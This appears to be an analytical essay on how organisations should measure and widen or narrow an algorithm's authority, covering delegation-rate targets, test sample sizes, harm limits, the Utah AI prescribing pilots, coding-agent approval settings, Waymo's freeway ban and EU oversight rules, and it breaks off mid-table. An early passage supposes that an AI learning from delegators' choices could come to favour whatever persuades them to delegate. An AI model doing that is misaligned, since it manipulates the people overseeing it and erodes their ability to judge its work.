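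At Amazon, for example, employees recently ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told them that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained about the employee's low use of AI. HRD's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it* blames weekly usage targets and the leaderboard's visibility. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard and says that the leaderboard had done its job.

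Trivial tasks mostly waste money. Ranking an office's teams by delegation rate would do more harm, because the easiest way to go from 70% to 85% is to delegate 150 type B cases, which would result in wrong decisions for 30 more claimants.

One argument for usage targets is that most people won't change how they work without some incentive, as Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, points out. This is a good argument for getting staff to try an algorithm, but they can try it on old cases, where a poor choice harms nobody.

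A team under pressure can also raise its delegation rate without delegating any more cases. If the office split each type A claim into two decisions, one on eligibility and one on the amount, the algorithm would make 1,400 of 1,700 decisions, and the rate would rise from 70% to 82%.

Persuasive explanations can also raise the delegation rate without improving decisions. Asking people how much they trust the algorithm won't reveal this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that people can report high trust in a system that aligns with them without any sign that they rely on it appropriately. An AI system that learns from delegators' choices could come to favour whatever persuades them to delegate, even if its developers don't intend this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a measure can stop serving its purpose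 very quickly when AI agents optimise it faster than people can supervise them.

In a preference test, the simplest trick is a weak comparison. Suppose medics compare one decision at a time and prefer whichever algorithm did what they would have done. If both did, or neither did, they pick at random. Then

preference for the aligned algorithm = 50% + ½ × (its match rate − the baseline's match rate)

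where the match rate is how often an algorithm does what the medic would have done. An aligned algorithm with a match rate of 80% gets a preference of 60% over a baseline that matches 60% of the time, and 85% over a baseline that matches 10% of the time. It could therefore meet both of DARPA's targets without changing at all. Against a baseline that matches half the time, even a perfect algorithm gets only 75%. Medics who see a whole series of decisions can notice a pattern, so real preferences may be higher than the formula suggests, but they still depend on the baseline.

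DARPA left the teams building the aligned algorithms to supply the baselines, and suggested they could make one by switching off the attributes in their own algorithm. This isolates the effect of the attributes, but the developers benefit if the baseline performs poorly. The evaluators could remove the temptation to weaken it by approving each baseline before testing starts and using at least one comparison algorithm in both phases.

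### A quality threshold and a limit on harm

A better plan sets a minimum standard of decision quality and a limit on harm for each phase, and reports the delegation rate that results. The standard should require people and the algorithm together to do better than either would alone. If it only required them to match what staff already achieve, a team could meet it by delegating nothing.

The harm limit is separate because a good average can hide the worst mistakes. Emergency medicine already has limits of this kind. Tam and colleagues cite a suggestion by the American College of Surgeons that, among trauma patients, no more than 5% should be under-triaged, meaning that staff treat them as less urgent than they are. For over-triage, the opposite mistake, the acceptable rate is 25% to 35%. None of the nine studies would have met these criteria. Even the hospital with 82.9% accuracy under-triaged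 8.8% of its patients, so it would have passed an accuracy target of 80% and failed the limit on harm. (Tam and colleagues caution that the limits may not suit patients without injuries.)

In disaster triage, which Tam and colleagues left out, accuracy can be a much poorer guide to harm. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* summarises one study in which a method called SALT put 65 of 100 patients at the right level and under-triaged 30. In another, START got only 66 of 148 patients right (45%) but under-triaged just three. It over-triaged 79 (53%), which could overwhelm a hospital. The patients differed, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they do show that the more accurate result can leave far more urgent patients waiting.

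A programme with several criteria needs a rule for combining them. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) describes a traffic-light system that medical researchers use to decide whether a small pilot trial should lead to a full one. Before the pilot starts, researchers decide which results on each criterion will count as red (stop), amber (make changes) or green (go). The decision then follows the worst result. Researchers designed the method for practical matters such as recruitment, but the rule suits delegation well because a team can't offset exceeding a harm limit with a strong result on preference.

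In the Moment could use the same structure. Its quality threshold would be a test of medical competence, and its harm limit would cap the share of decisions that an independent panel considers unacceptable. DARPA could keep 60% and 85% as predictions about what medics will prefer, which the experiment can test.

Teams can game a quality threshold too, since Goodhart's law applies to any measure. This is harder if an independent evaluator draws new cases at random and keeps the answers from the developers. Each of the two criteria also makes the other harder to game. A benefits algorithm that approved every claim would never wrongly refuse anyone, but it would fail the quality threshold because of its wrongful payments.

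### How many choices and cases a test needs

A preference of 60% in a small test may be luck. If medics have no preference at all and make 20 choices, they will still pick the aligned algorithm at least 60% of the time in about one test out of four. The usual way to choose a sample size is to accept a 5% chance of finding a preference, in either direction, when there is none, and to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent choices needed to tell a preference of p₁ from one of p₀ is then approximately

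n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

*Statistical primer* lists 1.96 and 0.842 among the conventional values, and they correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives (0.98 + 0.412)² ÷ 0.01, or about 194 choices, for distinguishing 60% from 50%.

| True preference | Compared with | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 194 |
| 85% | 50% | 14 |
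| 85% | 60% | 26 |
| 85% | 80% | 471 |

The small numbers are rough, because the formula is less reliable for small samples. A tester who cares only whether the preference is above 50%, not whether it is below, needs fewer choices, about 160 for the first row according to the tables by Lewis and colleagues. The last row shows that the discrepancy in DARPA's announcement matters in practice, because testers would need hundreds of choices to tell whether an algorithm had reached the figure in the announcement's table or only the one in its text.

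A test with 194 choices can show that a preference is above 50%, but not that it has reached 60%. If the true preference is exactly 60%, the observed preference will fall below 60% about half the time. A programme should therefore decide in advance whether its target applies to the observed preference or to the lower end of its margin of error.

These calculations assume that every choice is independent. Repeated choices by one person count for less, because someone who likes an algorithm once will probably like it again. The survey paper *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group gives the same answer and asking more than one of them adds nothing. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by

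1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is how similar one person's choices are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). The correction can be large. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* applies it to 13 measurements of each child with a ρ of 0.57, which multiplies the number of measurements needed by almost eight.

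If ρ is 0.3, telling 60% from 50% takes:

| Choices per person | People | Total choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 4 | 93 | 372 |
| 20 | 65 | 1,300 |

With a ρ of 0.3, the test needs at least 59 people, however many choices each person makes. The 256 choices that McVay and colleagues analysed, four per person, then carry about as much information as 135 independent choices. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a true preference of 60%. The test also needs a range of scenarios, because the judgements of 194 medics on one scenario reveal little about how medics would judge another.

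To check a harm limit, the tester needs to know how high the true error rate could be when testing has found few or no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Sixty cases without an error are enough for a limit of 5%, while a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. The upper bound on the true rate rises to about 4.7/n with one error and about 6.3/n with two.

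The cases used to measure how often the algorithm makes an error must be a random sample of those it will handle in which that error is possible. For example, testing it on a thousand claims from people who aren't entitled to anything doesn't measure how often it wrongly refuses people who are.

### A plan for three phases

Suppose the office counts a decision as a serious error if it leaves an entitled family with no income. It wants to be 95% confident that the algorithm makes such errors in no more than 1% of the cases it decides. By the third phase, developers have raised the algorithm's accuracy on type B to 75%, but most cases are now type B.

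| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out which cases the algorithm decides better | Try delegation on those cases | Try it on a harder mix |
| Cases | 300 type A, 100 type B | 700 type A, 300 type B | 300 type A, 700 type B |
| Who decides | Staff, with the algorithm tested on the same cases | Algorithm on type A, staff on type B | Algorithm on type A, staff on type B |
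| Quality threshold | Algorithm right in clearly more than half of type A disagreements | At least 867 right | At least 838 right |
| Serious errors allowed on type A | 0 of 300 | 2 of 700 | 0 of 300 |
| Expected result on quality | Algorithm right in 45 of 60 disagreements | 905 right | 845 right |
| Delegation rate (reported) | 0% | 70% | 30% |

In the first phase, the harm limit determines how many type A cases the office needs. Staff and the algorithm disagree on a fifth of these cases, and the algorithm is right in three quarters of the disagreements. By the formula above, the office would need 29 disagreements, or about 145 cases, to show that the algorithm is better. It would need 300 cases to rule out a serious error rate of 1%.

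The later quality thresholds are based on the score of whichever decider would do better alone. That is the algorithm in the second phase, with 845 cases right, and the staff in the third, with 815. The thresholds are set 22 and 23 cases higher, at 867 and 838, so that a team is unlikely to pass by luck. The third threshold is lower than the second because the cases are harder. Had the threshold stayed at 867, an office that was dividing its work as well as it could would have failed.

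If all goes as expected, the office passes every phase with delegation rates of 0%, 70% and 30%. A manager with targets of 60% and then 85% would call the third phase a failure and press staff to hand over 550 type B cases.

An algorithm that is well within the harm limit can still fail the test by chance. One that makes a serious error in one case out of 500 has a 45% chance of making at least one in 300 cases. The office should therefore treat one or two serious errors in the first phase as amber, find the cause, correct it and test the algorithm on 300 new cases. It should also decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, because an algorithm with a true serious-error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

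Developers might later raise the algorithm's accuracy on type B to 85%, and the best share of cases to delegate would then rise from 30% to 100%. The office should wait for more evidence before delegating that much. If staff and the algorithm make mistakes independently, it takes about 900 type B cases to show reliably that 85% is better than 80%, and the third phase has only 700. The office would also need to check separately for serious errors on type B, because good results on type A don't show how the algorithm fails on cases that are hard for it.

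## Widening and narrowing an algorithm's authority in practice

An algorithm's authority is the range of cases it may decide without prior review. Some organisations already change this authority in steps, as the office would under its three-phase plan. They differ in who makes the change and how much evidence they require for it.

| | What widens the algorithm's authority | What narrows it | Who decides |
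|---|---|---|---|
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | High agreement with physicians, with no dangerous omissions | A severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach | State officials |
| Coding agents | A user changes a setting, or the company changes the default | The user interrupts the agent or changes the setting back | The user and the company |
| Waymo's cars on Californian freeways | Evidence that the company has fixed the problem | Repeated dangerous incidents | The state's motor vehicle regulator |

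### Acne prescriptions in Utah

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a one-year pilot, begun by Nolla Health in October 2026, in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment, which it can choose only from a fixed list of topical medicines. Severe acne, pregnancy and several other conditions are "hard stops", for which the AI must refuse the patient or pass them to a physician.

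The pilot has three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions for about 500 patients and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. It also says two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

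For patients the AI accepts, the delegation rate rises from 0% in the first stage to 100% in the second. The move to the third stage doesn't change the rate, but it lowers the chance that someone notices a mistake.

The state says that pilots move forward "on evidence, not on schedule", so treating 100 patients isn't enough. Nolla can apply to move forward only if physicians agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI missed no hard stops. This rule combines a quality threshold with a harm limit, much as the office's plan does.

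Still, 100 patients is a small test. By the 3/n rule, 100 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate near 3%, and 500 with a rate near 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, because a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using the cream, but they would be far too high for a medicine that could kill someone.

The evidence on hard stops will be weaker, because only patients who have one can show whether the AI misses it. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testing the AI on invented patients with hard stops would be much faster, and the state plans for outside organisations to stress-test the safeguards.

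The 95% agreement rate also has a margin of error. After 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be as low as 89%. The rate measures how often physicians follow the AI's recommendations, so it will be too high if they tend to defer to the AI. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so at least one overseer has an interest in its success.

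Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier tests, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If the 96% applies to those cases, clinicians disagreed with up to 400 recommendations. It matters how many of these would have harmed someone and how many were a choice between two reasonable creams.

Some critics object to testing medical AI on the public at all. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, which also discusses Utah, argues that risks such as invented facts and erratic answers should be measured "before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs". This objection is weak against Nolla's first stage, in which a physician approves every prescription. It is stronger against the second, in which review comes the next day, too late to prevent a mistake.

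### What would stop the pilot

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months from its launch, and the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Any change to the safety protocol, however, must be signed by all parties, so officials need Nolla's signature to make the protocol even a little stricter, though they can shut down the pilot without it. The power to end the pilot probably gives them enough leverage to get such changes.

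Nolla must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then loses its authority immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. The rule is clear and Nolla knows it in advance, but acne creams seldom cause severe harm, so the AI could get gradually worse at choosing them without triggering it.

Federal regulators might also intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

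### Moving one group of medicines at a time

Utah already had a pilot in which an AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions first written by a physician. Physicians were still checking the AI's work seven months after the pilot began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed any renewal the first didn't approve, and counting approval by either one raised the figure to 97%. Under the 95% rule that applies to Nolla, Doctronic would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. The second measure is too generous, because no second physician checked the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

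The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them, and one of the company's founders said that it could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI was too cautious in the same share of all the cases where it didn't recommend renewal (28% of the total), tuning could raise the share it renews from 72% to about 81%. But the company would need new evidence that the AI can tell these cases from the 69% it was right to escalate.

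In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. The state kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board.

The state has also changed the rule for letting the AI renew prescriptions without prior review. Originally, the pilot could drop prior review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must still approve the change.

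Suppose that 245 of the first 250 prescriptions were for high blood pressure and five were for depression. Under the old rule, the AI could have started renewing antidepressants alone after those five cases. Even if it made no errors in them, its true error rate could be as high as 45%. After 250 cases without an error, that upper limit is about 1.2%. The new rule is therefore an improvement, but ten groups of medicines would need 2,500 prescriptions, and a rarely used group might never reach its 250.

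### Coding agents that stop asking

Programmers can give a coding agent more authority without a regulator's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could choose to let it act without asking. jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI research, summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. In the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time.

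The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts the study, attributes the increase to "a steady accumulation of trust", and partly to users configuring the product to their liking. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures cover only people who signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been keener to delegate from the start, and those who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

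Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. They did delegate more, but the approval figures alone would exaggerate how much control they gave up.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several plans. This mode lets the agent work longer without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested, and that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

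The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention, because most requests are probably safe. Someone who approves 97% of 1,000 requests rejects 30. If 20 of the 1,000 were dangerous, those 30 rejections could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them. The company could check whether users are paying attention by planting harmless test requests that any careful person would refuse.

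The new default also makes the share of unapproved work harder to interpret, because that share can now rise due to Anthropic's change of setting even if no user trusts the agent more. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes, but those customers may differ from the ones who didn't adopt it, and the increase doesn't show that the changes were better.

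### How much AI research does AI lead?

In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) cites a Google DeepMind report that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

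The Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures measure different things, so subtracting 88% from 100% does not show that Anthropic delegates about twice as much as Google DeepMind. Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development work, based on ratings by its own models, while Google DeepMind's is a share of code changes. The companies also count human involvement differently. Suppose an AI plans, writes and tests a change, and an engineer corrects one mistake. Anthropic could count this as work that Claude led, because its figure includes work under human supervision, but Google DeepMind could count it as a change that needed a human.

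Neither figure is a delegation rate. People supervised the work that Claude led and may have reviewed it before it took effect, and a code change that needed no steering may still have needed approval. The figures also don't show whether either company gave AI the right share of the work. To find out, each company would have to compare projects led by AI with similar ones led by people, including the harm caused by mistakes. Anthropic would need to repeat the comparison often, since its figure rose so much in six months.

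### Waymo loses access to freeways

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

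The DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides everywhere. Its cars had been allowed on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That overall record could not have settled whether the cars should use freeways, because a car can be much safer than people on most roads and still be dangerous near a construction crew, just as the office's algorithm is better than staff overall but worse on type B.

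The ban covers all driverless freeway travel, not just closures, so it is broader than the problem. This may be sensible, because telling a car to avoid closures achieves little if it can't recognise them, while it can easily tell whether it is on a freeway. Any limit on an algorithm's authority has to depend on something that the algorithm or its operator can recognise beforehand.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. A numerical condition would be harder to meet before the problem is fixed. For example, to be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would have to show that they had encountered about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering any. Waymo can still collect this evidence because it is continuing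 to test with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

### Working rules for changing authority

It is usually better to change an algorithm's authority for one type of case than for all of them. If the office's algorithm starts making more mistakes on type A claims from self-employed people, the office can take back those claims and leave the rest with the algorithm. However, each type of case needs its own evidence, so an office that divides its work too finely will never have enough cases of any one type to approve the algorithm for it.

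People should also keep reviewing a random sample of the decisions they have delegated, because complaints and incident reports reveal only the mistakes somebody notices. A patient given the wrong acne cream, for example, may blame their skin rather than the treatment.

The number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage of decisions sampled. Suppose the AI makes an error in 1% of prescriptions. If it issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. If it issues 200, the chance is 18%. A small pilot therefore needs to review a larger share of its decisions than a large one.

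Finally, before an organisation takes a step, it should decide what would make it reverse that step. Once an algorithm has taken over, managers may have announced savings and moved staff to other work, which gives them reasons to explain away poor results. A numerical trigger for reversal can also catch a gradual decline that Nolla's list of emergencies might not cover.

For example, the office could check 100 random type A decisions a month and return type A cases to staff if ten or more are wrong. While the algorithm is 95% accurate, the chance of this in any month is about 3%. If its accuracy falls to 85%, no better than the staff's, the chance is about 94%. Even if accuracy stays at 95%, there is a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The office should therefore have staff decide type A cases for a few weeks while it investigates, rather than abandon the algorithm immediately.

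Giving work back to people can be the riskier choice. Staff make more mistakes than the algorithm on type A, and a passenger who can't take a Waymo may travel with a human driver who is more likely to crash. An emergency reversal should be quick, but it should come with a review date and a test for restoring the algorithm's authority.

A reversal also requires people who are free to do the work. If Nolla's AI loses its authority, physicians will have to review every prescription again from that day, and the more patients the service has by then, the more physicians it will need.

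## Adding the effects on skill, responsibility and shared errors

If Nolla's AI lost its authority, the physicians who took over would need to be both free to do the work and good at it, but people get less practice at tasks they delegate. The rule for dividing cases leaves out this loss of practice because it assumes that the choice on one case doesn't affect any other. It also leaves out who can be held responsible for a mistake when an algorithm decides, and what happens when many organisations use the same algorithm and make the same errors. Not all of these effects are reasons to delegate less.

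### Doctors who got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen and ran on some days but not others.

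The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and may be partly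 due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than the 28.4% they found without it a few months earlier. That difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, but a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain why doctors did no better with the AI's help than they had before.

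A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
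|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

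Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people who usually have help look less carefully on days without it, and recover once it is permanently removed. The cause affects planning because a lapse in attention may need only a warning and a few weeks of closer checks, while a lost skill needs retraining.

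Other evidence is also mildly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors also gain experience over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations, but the study covered only six doctors.

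In all of these studies, the doctors examined every patient themselves. People who delegate cases don't see them, so they might lose more skill than the doctors did.

### When delegation changes the comparison

Suppose a staff shortage forces the office to hand all 1,000 cases to the algorithm for a year. When the shortage ends, the office tests its staff again to decide whether they should take back the 300 type B cases. Before the shortage, staff were right on 80% of these and the algorithm on 60%. The table shows who should handle these cases according to the test, if staff time is free.

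| Staff accuracy on type B now | Right answers if staff take type B back | Right answers if the algorithm keeps everything | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 905 | 845 | 70% |
| 70% | 875 | 845 | 70% |
| 60% | 845 | 845 | 70% or 100% |
| 55% | 830 | 845 | 100% |

If staff accuracy has dropped to 55%, full delegation comes out best on the test. That result is correct for the staff as they are today, but only because a year of full delegation made them worse. The algorithm hasn't improved, and the office gets 60 fewer cases right than it used to.

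The office should therefore compare the algorithm with what its staff could do after retraining, and include the cost. If a right decision is worth £100 and staff time costs £10 a case, retrained staff would add right decisions worth £6,000 per 1,000 cases and use £3,000 of their time. Retraining that cost £15,000 would pay for itself after 5,000 cases.

Preventing the loss of skill may be easier. During the shortage, each type B case that staff decided would have added an average of 0.2 right answers, so the office should have given staff as many type B cases as it could manage and shared them among everyone. For type A, staff can practise on the random sample of delegated cases that they already decide for testing. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, similarly recommend that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the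 AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. They argue that it isn't harmful in itself for doctors to practise one skill less and focus on others, as long as the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the AI failed.

Skill loss is mainly a reason to choose some cases for staff to practice on. It justifies a permanently lower delegation rate only if staff can't keep their skill any other way.

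### What EU law requires of overseers

European law assumes that someone competent is watching. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

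- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

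Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review a decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (This rule has exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.) The office could therefore delegate its type A cases under Article 14 if someone could monitor, overrule and stop the algorithm, though other laws may limit fully automated decisions.

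These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment meant to simplify the Act. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, sets out the change:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring or screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

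The amendment's preamble, in the version from the Council of the EU, mentions delays to the technical standards that would help developers comply.

### Blame without control

An organisation can easily appoint an overseer who controls very little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people stop worrying about an AI once a human is overseeing it.

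Suppose the office has one employee sign the algorithm's decisions on 100 type B cases a day, which leaves about four minutes for each. The algorithm gets 40 wrong. The employee notices four of these mistakes and approves everything else, so 36 wrong decisions go out with the employee's signature. With enough time to decide the cases alone, the employee would have got only 20 wrong.

If a family complains, the office can point to the employee's signature. The employee had the authority to reject any of the 100 decisions, but not the time to find out which were wrong. Knowing that people tend to over-rely on algorithms wouldn't have helped much with that, and people can defer without noticing, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Blaming only the employee would be unfair. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the developer and the organisation, not on the overseer.

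The office could make better use of the same working day by giving the employee 40 of the cases to decide from scratch, with ten minutes for each, and openly delegating the other 60. The employee would get 32 right and the algorithm 36, for a total of 68 instead of 64. The official delegation rate on these cases would rise from 0% to 60%, and the employee would answer only for decisions they had really made. Concern about responsibility can therefore be a reason to report a higher delegation rate and to choose more carefully which cases people handle.

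### An algorithm with an owner

Someone still has to answer for the 60 delegated cases. There is a good argument that a well-tested algorithm with a named owner provides more accountability than a group of people deciding separately.

One advantage of using a single algorithm is that an unusual error rate is easier to detect. Suppose the office's 20 staff decide 50 cases each, and 19 of them wrongly refuse 5% of claims while one wrongly refuses 10%. That person would make about five wrongful refusals, but about two of the other 19 would make at least five by chance, so a manager couldn't tell who had the higher rate. If an algorithm deciding all 1,000 cases had a 10% rate, it would make about 100 wrongful refusals instead of the 50 expected at 5%, a difference far too large to be chance.

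An investigator can also test an algorithm for bias by swapping the families' home towns and rerunning the case, a test that cannot be repeated reliably with an employee who has already decided it. When the owner corrects a fault in the algorithm, the correction applies to every later case.

This argument is convincing where the office can check the answers and the owner knows the algorithm's error rates, can suspend it and must explain its decisions to claimants. An owner who can't suspend the algorithm is in much the same position as the employee with 100 decisions to sign. The argument is weaker where experts disagree about what a good decision is. A family may also reasonably want to put its case to a person who can consider circumstances the form doesn't cover. These are reasons to keep particular cases with people, not to lower the delegation rate for every kind of case.

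### When everyone uses the same algorithm

An algorithm's consistency makes it easy to investigate, but also means that it repeats the same mistakes wherever it is used. Economists and computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unexpected goes wrong. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants either with its own human evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

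In a small example, firms choose among three applicants, one strong and two weak. Each firm hires one person, and the firms pick in random order. A human evaluator ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The algorithm is more accurate and ranks the strong applicant first 70% of the time.

Now suppose the firms do this 100 times. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks first hires the strong applicant 70 times. The other firm hires the next applicant on the same list, who is the strong one 15 times. Together they hire the strong applicant 85 times.

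If both use human evaluators, the first firm succeeds only 60 times. In the other 40 rounds, the second firm uses a fresh ranking to choose between the strong applicant and a weak one. It ranks the strong applicant higher 70% of the time, which adds 28 successes for a total of 88. Because the second firm judges independently, it catches more of the first firm's mistakes.

| | Strong hires for each firm, on average | Total |
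|---|---|---|
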